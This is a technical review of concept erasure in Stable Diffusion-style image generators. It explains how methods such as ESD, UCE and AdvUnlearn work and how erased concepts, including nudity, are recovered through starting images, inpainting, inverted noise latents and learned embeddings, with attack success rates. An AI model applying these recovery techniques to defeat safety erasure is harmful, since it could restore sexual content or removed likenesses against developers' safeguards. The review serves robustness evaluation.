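# Recovering erased concepts from image generators through image inputs, starting noise and latents

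## How image generators are steered and how concepts are erased from them

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the way it samples, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. The concept can be an object such as a church or a parachute, a painter's style, a particular person, or a kind of content such as nudity. Most methods identify the concept by its name. To erase churches, a developer gives the method the word "church", and the method adjusts the model until prompts containing that word produce something else. This kind of erasure is text-based, meaning that its training loss or weight edit depends on prompts or on text embeddings, the vectors a model converts prompts into.

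Image generators also accept inputs other than text. A user can supply a photograph to alter or choose the random noise from which generation begins. If a model draws a church from such an input after churches have been erased from it, that is a recovery, and it has two possible explanations. The model may have kept its knowledge of churches and lost only the link to the word (retained knowledge), or the tester may have put a church into the input and got it back (reproduction). Telling these apart requires some idea of how the model turns its inputs into a picture.

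### From noise to picture

Nearly all the tests use latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. The model does all its generating on latents, which takes far less computation than working on pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings. In Stable Diffusion, the public family of models built on this design, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A denoiser generates the new latent by predicting the noise in a noisy one.

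The prompt reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries Q come from the noisy latent, the keys K and values V come from the text embeddings, and d is the length of a query vector. For each spot in the picture, the model compares the query with every word's key and mixes the values, giving more weight to the words that match best. One matrix turns the embeddings into keys and another turns them into values, and many erasure methods edit these two matrices.

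To train the denoiser, developers take the latent of a training picture, z₀, and bury it in Gaussian noise ε. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the mixture as

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. At a_t = 0.25, for instance, the latent holds the picture at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. The denoiser sees z_t, the step number and the caption, and training reduces the squared error of its guess at ε.

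Generation runs the other way. It begins with the starting noise, a latent that the sampler normally draws at random, and removes a little noise at each step. In the sampler of Song and colleagues, known as DDIM, each step first uses the predicted noise ε̂ to estimate the finished latent, and then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower level:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

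The general version of this step also adds fresh random noise. DDIM sets that term to zero, so with the model and prompt fixed, the starting latent alone determines the image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) explains. Choosing the starting noise therefore selects one of the images the model can produce.

One more ingredient matters later. Samplers strengthen the pull of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, the technique of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they drop the condition (here, the caption) from a random share of examples, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step the denoiser then makes two predictions, one for the prompt c and one for the empty prompt ∅, and the sampler combines them with a guidance scale s:

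$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, equal to s − 1. When s exceeds 1, the sampler amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. Every step uses the empty-prompt prediction, whatever the user typed, and if the user typed nothing, it is the only prediction used.

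### Why developers erase instead of retraining, and how

The obvious way to stop a model from drawing something is to leave it out of the training pictures, but this takes a lot of computation and works only partly. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts liable to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector still flagged 417 of the new model's outputs, against 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Filtering also has side effects that are hard to foresee. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing one kind of unwanted content can expose another.

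A filter on finished images takes almost no compute, but anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own machine has the code and can switch the filter off. Erasure is meant to prevent this by changing the weights themselves, and it also takes little compute. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users cannot circumvent their method even with access to the weights, a claim that much of the later literature in effect tests.

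ESD fine-tunes the denoiser for 1,000 steps so that its prediction for the concept's name moves away from the concept. It needs the concept's name but no example images. UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing*, uses a formula instead of training to compute new key and value matrices that give the erased name the effect of some harmless text. This takes under a minute.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a second formula yields a new embedding that brings the erased concept back in a model edited by UCE. Their method, RECE, alternates between finding such embeddings and erasing them, and takes three seconds.

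Adversarially trained erasure applies the same idea to fine-tuning. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which repeatedly searches for prompts that revive the concept and retrains the text encoder to resist them. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) similarly trains a lightweight eraser module against learned prompts. STEREO, a third method in this family, withstood an attack with learned embeddings that still worked against RACE, another adversarially trained eraser, though *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO reduces image quality. AdvUnlearn and Receler train only against text attacks, not against image inputs or manipulated noise latents.

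Inference-time methods intervene during sampling without changing the model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) includes two examples: Safe Latent Diffusion, which changes the guidance formula to steer sampling away from unwanted content, and SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embeddings before they reach the denoiser. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) instead intervenes on the value vectors inside cross-attention. These methods are flexible and need no retraining, but anyone who controls the code can delete the extra step, as Kumar, Joly and colleagues note in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

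### Where something other than text gets in

The prompt enters through the keys and values of cross-attention. Four other kinds of input take different routes.

A starting image can replace the pure noise that generation usually begins with. The encoder turns the user's picture into z₀, the noising formula adds some noise to it, and the denoiser works from the result, as in the editing method SDEdit. How much of the original survives depends on a_t, which sets the noise level. The denoiser has to generate most of the picture if the noise is heavy, but has little to do beyond cleaning up the original if it is light.

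In inpainting, the model fills in a masked region of an image. Rombach and colleagues included this among the uses of latent diffusion. The unmasked part of the image gives the denoiser information beyond the text prompt. For example, a church with its tower masked out is a strong hint to generate a tower.

Adapters are layers that developers add to a trained model so that it can take an image as a prompt. *AnyEdit* (2024) describes one common design. Each cross-attention layer for text has a second layer beside it, whose keys and values come from image features, and the model adds the two outputs. Because the second layer has its own key and value matrices, editing the text layer's matrices does not change it.

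The last route is the starting noise. A tester can replace the random latent with a chosen one, found either by tracing a picture back to a noise that regenerates it (inversion) or by searching. The IVO attack in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) combines the two by inverting a reference image of the erased concept, then adjusting the resulting latent until the erased model responds to the concept again. The survey by Kim and Qi defines the general attack problem with two unknowns, an adversarial prompt and an adversarial latent, but nearly all the attacks it describes manipulate the prompt or its embedding.

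Textual Inversion learns an embedding for a made-up word from reference images. It is a borderline case because the information comes from images but enters the model through its text input.

### What the tester has access to

A white-box tester can use the erased model's weights and gradients to compute how a small change to an input would change the output. A black-box tester doesn't have access to them. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests erased models with prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents, lets the black-box tester prepare an input on the original, unerased model and then use it on the erased one. Assuming access to the original is realistic for descendants of Stable Diffusion, because the original is public.

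Textual Inversion recovers erased concepts much more often when the attacker has access to the erased model. Embeddings learned on that model brought the concept back in 91.1% of images for ESD, 90.4% for UCE and 56.0% for Receler. Embeddings learned on the original model did so in only 41.2%, 35.7% and 12.4%, respectively. But when Weng and colleagues slightly perturbed the reference images first, still without access to the erased model, the figure for ESD rose to 74.0%. A low recovery rate without access to the erased model can therefore be due to either a weak attack or strong erasure.

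Some studies define an intermediate level of attacker access. In *DSS* (2026), which steers the denoiser's internal features during sampling, the attacker may submit any prompt, query the model repeatedly and optimise prompt embeddings, but may not tamper with the server or disable the defence. Kim and Qi consider access to the denoiser rare in practice. That seems true of hosted services but not of models with downloadable weights, where white-box access is normal. The input tests described here do not change the weights, but an attacker who has them could also retrain the model. Weng and colleagues cite work by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few samples revived erased concepts.

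### How a test counts a success

Researchers usually measure these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts whose output a detector classifies as showing the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues' optimised prompts had a success rate of 73.24% against a model from which ESD had erased nudity. Adding plain adversarial training to ESD lowered the rate to 43.48% but worsened image quality, raising FID from 18.18 to 26.48 (lower is better).

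*M-ErasureBench* instead reports a concept reproduction rate, the share of images in which the text-prompted object detector GroundingDINO finds the concept. Despite its name, the rate counts every recovery, including any that comes from retained knowledge.

Either rate needs to be compared with a baseline. For ten everyday classes of animals and vehicles, unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the named class in 96.1% of images. After erasure, plain prompts still produced it in 26.5% of images for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler. These averages cover a wide range across classes. With ESD, the rate was 59.3% for automobiles and 10.0% for birds, so a recovery rate of 60% would be far above the baseline for birds but barely above it for automobiles.

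Comparing rates across studies is harder still, because the detectors and their settings differ. NudeNet, the standard nudity detector, gives each exposed body part it finds a confidence score, and researchers choose the minimum score and which parts count. The IVO study uses a threshold of 0.45, and Gong and colleagues use 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only four labels. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, on the grounds that lower thresholds produce too many false alarms.

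These choices can change the results more than the effect under study does. Gong and colleagues counted 646 exposed body parts in the I2P images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 342 of those were feet, bellies and armpits, which the four-label rule would not register. The ESD paper flagged 796 images from the same model on the same prompts. Each flagged image contains at least one flagged part, so the count of parts should not be lower than the count of images, and the settings must have differed. Replacing NudeNet with a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture, adds another source of disagreement because the two may use different thresholds for severity, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* warns.

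Detecting objects and styles has its own difficulties. Many studies count an object as present if a standard image classifier ranks it first. *TILDE* (2026) argues that this limits research to the classes the classifier knows, and that it can miss a concept a person would recognise at once. For concepts with no established classifier, such as Pikachu, *GEM* (2026) instead asks Google's Gemini model a yes-or-no question. None of these detectors checks the quality of the rest of the image, so a model that produces only unrecognisable images would be scored as having erased the concept perfectly. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* therefore considers its detector scores alongside a vision-language model's judgement of the scene.

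### Which models the evidence comes from

The main experiments for ESD, RECE, AdvUnlearn and *M-ErasureBench* all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose denoiser is a U-Net, a type of convolutional network. Kumar and colleagues note that most evaluations of training-based erasure use only U-Net models. Newer diffusion models use transformers, and some leading generators use autoregression instead of diffusion, producing an image token by token or scale by scale.

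Erasure research has started to cover newer image generators. Kumar and colleagues erased styles and objects from two newer diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, and from the autoregressive model Infinity. *GEM* is designed for rectified-flow models, a type of diffusion model that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Older methods do not always work as well on newer generators. When *ScaleErasure* (2026) applied UCE to an autoregressive generator, NudeNet's count on I2P prompts fell by 38%, from 1,042 to 646. Gong and colleagues had measured a 71% drop with UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

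The gap is wider for image and noise inputs, because Kumar and colleagues attacked their newer models only with adversarial prompts. Autoregressive generators also have no starting noise in the sense used here, so findings about chosen noise latents do not apply to them directly.

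## What text-based erasure objectives change and what they leave alone

An erasure loss shows which of a model's predictions the training targets, so it gives a first idea of how the erased model will treat a photograph or a chosen starting noise. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes the form most of these losses share. One term makes the model's prediction for the erased prompt match its prediction for a neutral "anchor" prompt, and another keeps the predictions for unrelated prompts unchanged. Both terms compare the model's predictions for one piece of text with its predictions for another.

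*TINA* (2026), which attacks erased models without using text, concludes from this that erasure cuts the path from words to pictures and leaves the model's visual knowledge in place. The formulas of the individual methods support part of that conclusion.

### The ESD target

ESD begins with an aim that has nothing to do with prompts. Gandikota and colleagues want the new model to give each picture x the probability

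$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{orig}}(x)}{P_{\text{orig}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where P(c | x) is the original model's probability that x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A picture that is plainly a church should become less likely, whatever the user typed. Bayes' rule turns P(c | x) into a comparison between the prompted and the unprompted model, and taking gradients of the logarithms turns the probabilities into noise predictions. That gives the training target:

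$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the concept direction, which is the difference that the word "church" makes to the predicted noise. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this direction, and ESD subtracts a multiple of it.

The derivation started from all pictures, but the objective sets a target only for the new model's prediction for the prompt c, not for its empty-prompt prediction. The empty-prompt prediction on the right-hand side comes from a frozen copy of the original model.

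Suppose that at some noisy latent the original model predicts 0.2 for one entry of the noise with no prompt and 1.0 with the prompt "church". The concept direction is the difference, 0.8, so ESD's target at strength 1 is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original sampler used 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.2. After a perfect ESD edit, it uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.6 − 0.2) = −5.8, which pushes the image strongly away from churches. A run with an empty prompt still uses 0.2 if the edit has not changed that prediction.

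The empty-prompt prediction also reflects what the original model learned from pictures of churches. Developers drop some captions during training, including those of church pictures, so the denoiser learns to clean up a noisy church without a caption. An empty prompt will seldom produce a church from pure noise, since churches are a small share of the training pictures. But if the latent already holds the outline of a church, the original model's noise prediction will tend to sharpen that outline.

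ESD also computes its loss only on latents that the model generates during training. At each training step, the procedure prompts the model with the concept's name, stops partway through generation and measures the loss on the half-finished latent. Early in training, these latents are half-formed churches, but they should look less and less like churches as the model stops drawing them. ESD uses no example images, so the training never measures what the model does with the latent of a real church photograph.

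### The UCE edit

UCE edits the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer. For each old matrix W_old, Gandikota and colleagues look for the new matrix W that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\big\|Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\big\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\big\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\big\|^2 .$$

E holds the embeddings to erase, P holds the embeddings to preserve, and c* is the replacement for an erased embedding c. The replacement for an artist's name might be "art", while for nudity it is the empty prompt. The minimum has an exact solution:

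$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}W_{\text{old}}c_i^{*}c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)M^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}.$$

Every vector in this formula is a text embedding, and the formula includes no images, latents or noise levels. The queries, which are computed from image features, don't change, and neither do the layers outside cross-attention.

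The formula does reach beyond the erased word, however. For a single erased concept, subtracting W_old gives the change that the edit makes to any other embedding u:

$$(W-W_{\text{old}})\,u=\big(c^{\top}M^{-1}u\big)\;W_{\text{old}}(c^{*}-c).$$

The change always points from the old concept towards its replacement, and the number in the first bracket sets its size. In a successful edit, that number is close to 1 for the erased word and close to 0 for the preserved ones. The edited matrices also turn the empty prompt's embeddings into keys and values. If the developer puts the empty prompt on the preserved list, its keys and values barely change, so the erased model's empty-prompt prediction stays almost identical to the original model's. Otherwise, the prediction can shift by an amount that depends on the overlap. The UCE experiments on objects used no preserved concepts, so this shift could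 occur in them.

The edit doesn't block even all text prompts for the concept. According to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, closed-form methods of this kind represent a concept by the text encoder's response to a few short prompts that name it, and paraphrases that evoke the concept without naming it consistently bypass the edit.

### Which layers change

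ESD has two versions that use the same loss but train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the rest of the denoiser.

Gandikota and colleagues chose this split after looking at how each kind of layer contributes to an image. They generated two similar images of a car, using the word "car" in only one of the prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was there, while self-attention, in which parts of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases. They therefore recommend ESD-x for concepts tied to a name, such as a painter's style, and ESD-u for concepts that should disappear whatever the prompt.

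Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x left other painters' styles nearly intact, whereas ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from those styles. On I2P's sexual-content prompts, many of which don't explicitly mention sexual content, a pair of classifiers flagged 35% of outputs before erasure, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, with both versions at strength 3.

ESD-u's loss concerns only the prompted prediction, but it seems the better candidate for changing what the model does without text because an empty-prompt run also passes through the layers it trains. Even with prompts, ESD-u does not always erase the concept. An image classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's images for the church prompt and in 54.2% after ESD-u. For parachutes, the share fell from 98.0% to 23.8%. In some cases the model had lost only distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs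 of parachutes. UCE reduced the share to 8.4% for churches and 1.4% for parachutes while changing only cross-attention layers. A denoiser can therefore score low on prompts that name the object while its visual layers remain unchanged.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by supplying the missing signal inside the network. They ran the original model on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and recorded the difference in its internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into separate features, to pick out a few dozen features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They then added the original model's values for those features to the erased model's activations while it generated from a prompt naming the concept. The table gives the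 share of test images in which a detector found the concept again.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% | 92% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random features of the same strength brought the concept back in at most 8% of images for these methods and objects. The results for cats and fire hydrants are what one would expect if ESD-u altered the layers that turn a concept signal into a picture, while ESD-x and UCE mostly altered the source of that signal. Bicycles came back every time under all three methods, which does not fit this explanation.

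Two things limit what we can conclude from these figures. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to inject the features and reported the more successful one for each case. They also point out that the injected direction carries information about the concept, so the model may be generating the cat partly from what they supplied. The result shows that the later layers can still respond to a cat signal, but not that the erased model could produce one unaided.

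### A method that protects the empty-prompt prediction

ESD and UCE set no target for the empty-prompt prediction. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) deliberately holds it in place to protect image quality. If the empty-prompt prediction drifts while the model unlearns one concept, guided images of everything else drift too.

Their method edits only the concept direction. Leaving out scaling factors, its loss is

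$$\big\|[\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,\varnothing)]-[\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,\varnothing)]\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,\varnothing)\big\|^2,$$

where c′ is the replacement concept. The first term gives the erased word the same effect on the noise as the replacement. While computing it, the training treats the new model's empty-prompt prediction as a constant, so this term cannot be satisfied by moving that prediction. The second term penalises any movement that happens anyway, and λ sets how heavily.

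The quality benefit is large. On 1,000 random objects, the edited model's images had a structural similarity of 0.762 to the original model's images from the same noise (1 means identical), compared with 0.231 for ESD. But the method erased less nudity than ESD, lowering a nudity detector's score from 0.69 to 0.33, while ESD lowered it to 0.04.

If the second term works as intended, an erased model given an empty prompt behaves like the original model, at least on latents similar to those used in training. This makes the design nearly ideal for a tester who has a photograph. Preserving image quality directly conflicts with removing visual knowledge here, because both depend on the same prediction.

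### Adversarial training stays on the text side

Adversarial training may not close the gap, because its coverage depends on where it searches for inputs that revive the erased concept.

*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) keeps ESD's target but replaces the concept's embedding c on the left-hand side with c + δ, where δ is a small perturbation found by searching for one that brings the concept back. The model learns to give the erased response for a small neighbourhood of embeddings around the word. This lowered the success rate of optimised prompts from 68% to 38% for churches and from 60% to 38% for parachutes. But the latents still come from prompted generation, and the training perturbs only the embedding.

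AdvUnlearn has the same restriction. Its search may change a limited number of tokens in the prompt, or add a prefix in embedding space. Zhang and colleagues also penalise any departure from the original model's predictions on a retain set of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. A language model removed prompts related to the erased concept from this set. The remaining prompts are the sort of harmless text that a tester might type alongside a photograph of a church, and the loss trains the model to keep its original behaviour on them.

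Zhang and colleagues chose to train the text encoder in the final version of AdvUnlearn because adversarial training worked much better there than on the denoiser. Optimised prompts recovered nudity in 21.13% of attempts when the researchers trained the text encoder and 64.79% when they trained the denoiser, with similar image quality. They present the trained encoder as a plug-in that can protect other diffusion models. The denoiser it plugs into keeps its original weights, including what it learned about how churches look. HiRM, from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), also leaves the denoiser unchanged because it updates only the first block of the text encoder.

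Even among text-based attacks, those that search a wider range of inputs recover erased concepts more often. Against AdvUnlearn, optimised prompts recovered churches in 6% of attempts and parachutes in 14%. Embeddings learned from example images, which can lie anywhere in embedding space, recovered churches in 36% and parachutes in 48%. Starting images and chosen noise are even further from the inputs sampled during erasure training.

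Adding more words to the erasure does not seem to solve the problem. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) erased nudity with ESD using increasingly long word lists, and found that the benefit soon levelled off while image quality got worse. They conclude that text alone represents a concept poorly. They also report that the images of the concept that erased models still produce have higher CLIP similarity to other generated images of it than to the word for it. The CLIP comparison is weak evidence, because CLIP tends to place any two images closer together than an image and a word. The levelling-off is more convincing, though it comes from one concept and one erasure method.

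### How far the argument goes

The formulas show that text-based losses do not require any change in what the model does without text. *TINA* relies on the stronger claim that no such change happens. The formulas do not establish this, because the same weights produce both the prompted and the empty-prompt predictions, and as Hong and colleagues note, changing one can affect the other.

In the earlier example, ESD's loss is zero once the prompted prediction reaches −0.6, whether the empty-prompt prediction has stayed at 0.2 or the same weight changes have pulled it down to −0.6 as well. In the second case, an empty-prompt run changes as much as it would if the loss had required it. The guided value is also −0.6, compared with −5.8 in the first case, because the two predictions agree and guidance has no difference to amplify. Which outcome training reaches depends on the architecture, the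 layers it updates and how long it runs.

There is good evidence that text losses affect more than the concept they target. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one object class at a time with ESD-u, the classifier's accuracy on the nine other classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2% on average, although the loss did not include them. Erasing the French horn caused the largest drop, from 75.8% to 49.4%. These images were all generated from prompts, but a change large enough to spoil images of golf balls and petrol pumps could easily affect the empty-prompt prediction too.

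*All but One* includes a test of how erasure affects generation without a prompt. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0, which removes the penalty for moving the empty-prompt prediction. They then took real photographs containing the erased concept, traced them back to noise and regenerated them with the edited model. The concept disappeared from the regenerated pictures, even when they used no prompt. No term in the remaining loss targets generation without a prompt, so the effect must have come through the shared weights. When they repeated the test on four other erasure methods, including ESD, none gave comparable results. The evidence consists of example images without success rates, but it indicates that a text-keyed loss can remove a concept from text-free generation, although the usual ones did not do so in these examples.

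Results in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the amount of spillover varies between methods. They ran six text attacks and *TINA+* (2026), a successor to *TINA* that looks for a route back to a picture under the empty prompt, on models from which various methods had erased Van Gogh's style. *TINA+* produced the style in 76% of attempts on the original model, 68% after AdvUnlearn (which leaves the denoiser unchanged), 60% after ESD and 46% after STEREO. No text attack on STEREO succeeded more than 4% of the time. STEREO's training on text seems to have weakened the text-free route considerably without closing it. *TINA+* warns that some inversion paths are spurious, so some of these recoveries may not come from retained knowledge.

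The argument consequently applies with different force to different methods:

| Method | Weights it changes | What it requires of the empty-prompt prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn (final version), HiRM | Text encoder only | Denoiser is the original; only the empty prompt's embedding can shift |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Nothing, unless the developer lists the empty prompt as preserved |
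| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Nothing |
| ESD-u | Denoiser layers outside cross-attention | Nothing |
| RACE | Same layers as ESD, depending on the concept | Nothing |
| *All but One* | Output layers of self-attention and cross-attention | Must stay at its original value |

The argument is strongest for methods that edit only the text encoder. They leave the denoiser's visual knowledge intact, so the only open question is whether an input can reach it. UCE and ESD-x also leave everything outside cross-attention intact, but the edited layers still run on every input and may interfere. ESD-u and the versions of RACE that train the same layers are the hardest to judge because they alter the layers that shape the picture. The argument does not cover losses that directly set a target for the empty-prompt prediction, as the one in *VisualErase* does.

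Even a change in the empty-prompt prediction would not show that the model had lost the concept of churches. The change might remove churches, or it might only make all pictures worse. It might also appear on the latents visited during training but not on the latent of a real photograph. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between models that steer away from a concept and models that no longer contain it. A loss measured only on prompted predictions can be equally low for both.

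## Tests that give the erased model part of a picture

The loss formulas don't determine what an erased model does with a picture. The direct way to find out is to give a model that has had "church" erased an unfinished picture of a church and see whether it completes the church. Because the tester supplies part of the church, a success is stronger evidence when the model had more left to add. For some tests, that amount can be calculated.

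### How much of the picture survives the noise

SDEdit, the standard procedure for image-to-image generation, adds noise to a supplied picture up to the level of a chosen step, then denoises it as usual from there. Software normally presents this step as a "strength" setting. At half strength, a 50-step sampler runs only its last 25 steps.

Stable Diffusion's published noise schedule fixes how much of the picture is left at each point. The schedule has 1,000 steps. Step i replaces a fraction β_i of the latent's variance with fresh noise, and these fractions grow from 0.00085 to 0.012:

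$$\beta_i=\Big(\sqrt{0.00085}+\tfrac{i-1}{999}\big(\sqrt{0.012}-\sqrt{0.00085}\big)\Big)^2,\qquad a_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i).$$

Halfway through the schedule a_t is about 0.278, and at the last step it is about 0.0047. The table gives the resulting coefficients, √a_t for the picture and √(1 − a_t) for the noise:

| Position in the schedule | Picture | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
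| 50% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A viewer or a denoiser can still make out more of the picture than these numbers suggest. At the halfway point, the noise is 1.6 times as strong as the picture in any single entry of the latent. But the noise varies randomly from entry to entry, while a church tower covers many neighbouring entries. A picture 512 pixels wide has a latent of 64 × 64 positions. Averaging over a block of 16 × 16 positions, a sixteenth of the picture's area, divides the noise by 16 and leaves the picture's average unchanged. If that average is one unit, roughly the normal spread of latent values, it is ten times as large as the remaining noise halfway through the schedule, about twice as large at the 90% mark, and about equal to it at the last step.

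Noise destroys fine detail early, while the layout and large areas of colour last longest. At half strength, the model receives the silhouette of a church and has to supply the windows and stonework. At a quarter strength, a competent denoiser could probably return a recognisable church even if it had never been trained on pictures of one. Success at low strength is therefore almost no evidence that the erased model retains the concept. Even at full strength, a trace of the picture's overall brightness and colour remains, so the test differs slightly from starting with random noise.

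Inpainting instead divides the picture by area, and the model draws only the part inside a mask. An ordinary model can inpaint if the sampler overwrites everything outside the mask after each step with a copy of the real picture at the matching noise level. Other models are trained specially for the task and take the mask and the visible part of the picture as extra inputs. In both cases, self-attention lets the model use everything outside the mask, including the roofline that runs into it on either side.

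### An experiment with seven erasure methods

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports several such tests on the same erased models. The researchers erased 13 concepts, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ten were objects: a church, a parachute, a golf ball, a garbage truck, an airliner, a chainsaw, a cassette player, a French horn, a tench (a freshwater fish) and an English springer spaniel. Three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

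Five of the seven erasure methods are UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u and STEREO. The other two learn from pictures of the concept. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training: it takes 500 images of the concept, made by the original model, and changes the weights so that the denoising error on them goes up. The researchers stopped after at most 60 steps, since longer training easily ruins the whole model. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the concept more readily and then moves the original weights θ the opposite way:

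$$\theta_{\text{erased}}=\theta_{\text{orig}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{orig}}).$$

The table gives the percentage of images in which an image classifier ranked the erased object first. It omits styles, which the researchers scored by CLIP similarity instead. The original model scored 78.0%. "Handover" means the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model ran the rest. The last column gives accuracy on unerased concepts.

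| Method | Plain prompt | Textual Inversion | Optimised prompt | Handover after 5 | Handover after 10 | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
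| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The ESD models were trained for only 200 steps, a fifth of the number in the original recipe. That was enough to stop plain prompts from producing the erased concept, but longer training might have further changed how the models respond to pictures.

### Filling in a masked picture

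For the inpainting test, the researchers generated pictures of each concept with the original model and masked a central square covering about a fifth of each one. The classifier recognised the object in 77.7% of the pictures completed by the original model. For the erased models, the rate ranged from 61.7% with gradient ascent to 69.1% with UCE and ESD-x.

Those high scores are weak evidence of what the erased models retain, because the classifier judged the whole picture, and four fifths of it came from the original model. A church with a grey square in the middle might well be classified as a church too. Without a score for unfilled pictures, we can't tell how much the filling contributed.

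CLIP similarity to the concept's name, measured only inside the mask, is more informative. The unerased model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-x 26.8, RECE 26.3, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. The standard deviations are 2 to 3.5 points, so neighbouring scores are hard to tell apart.

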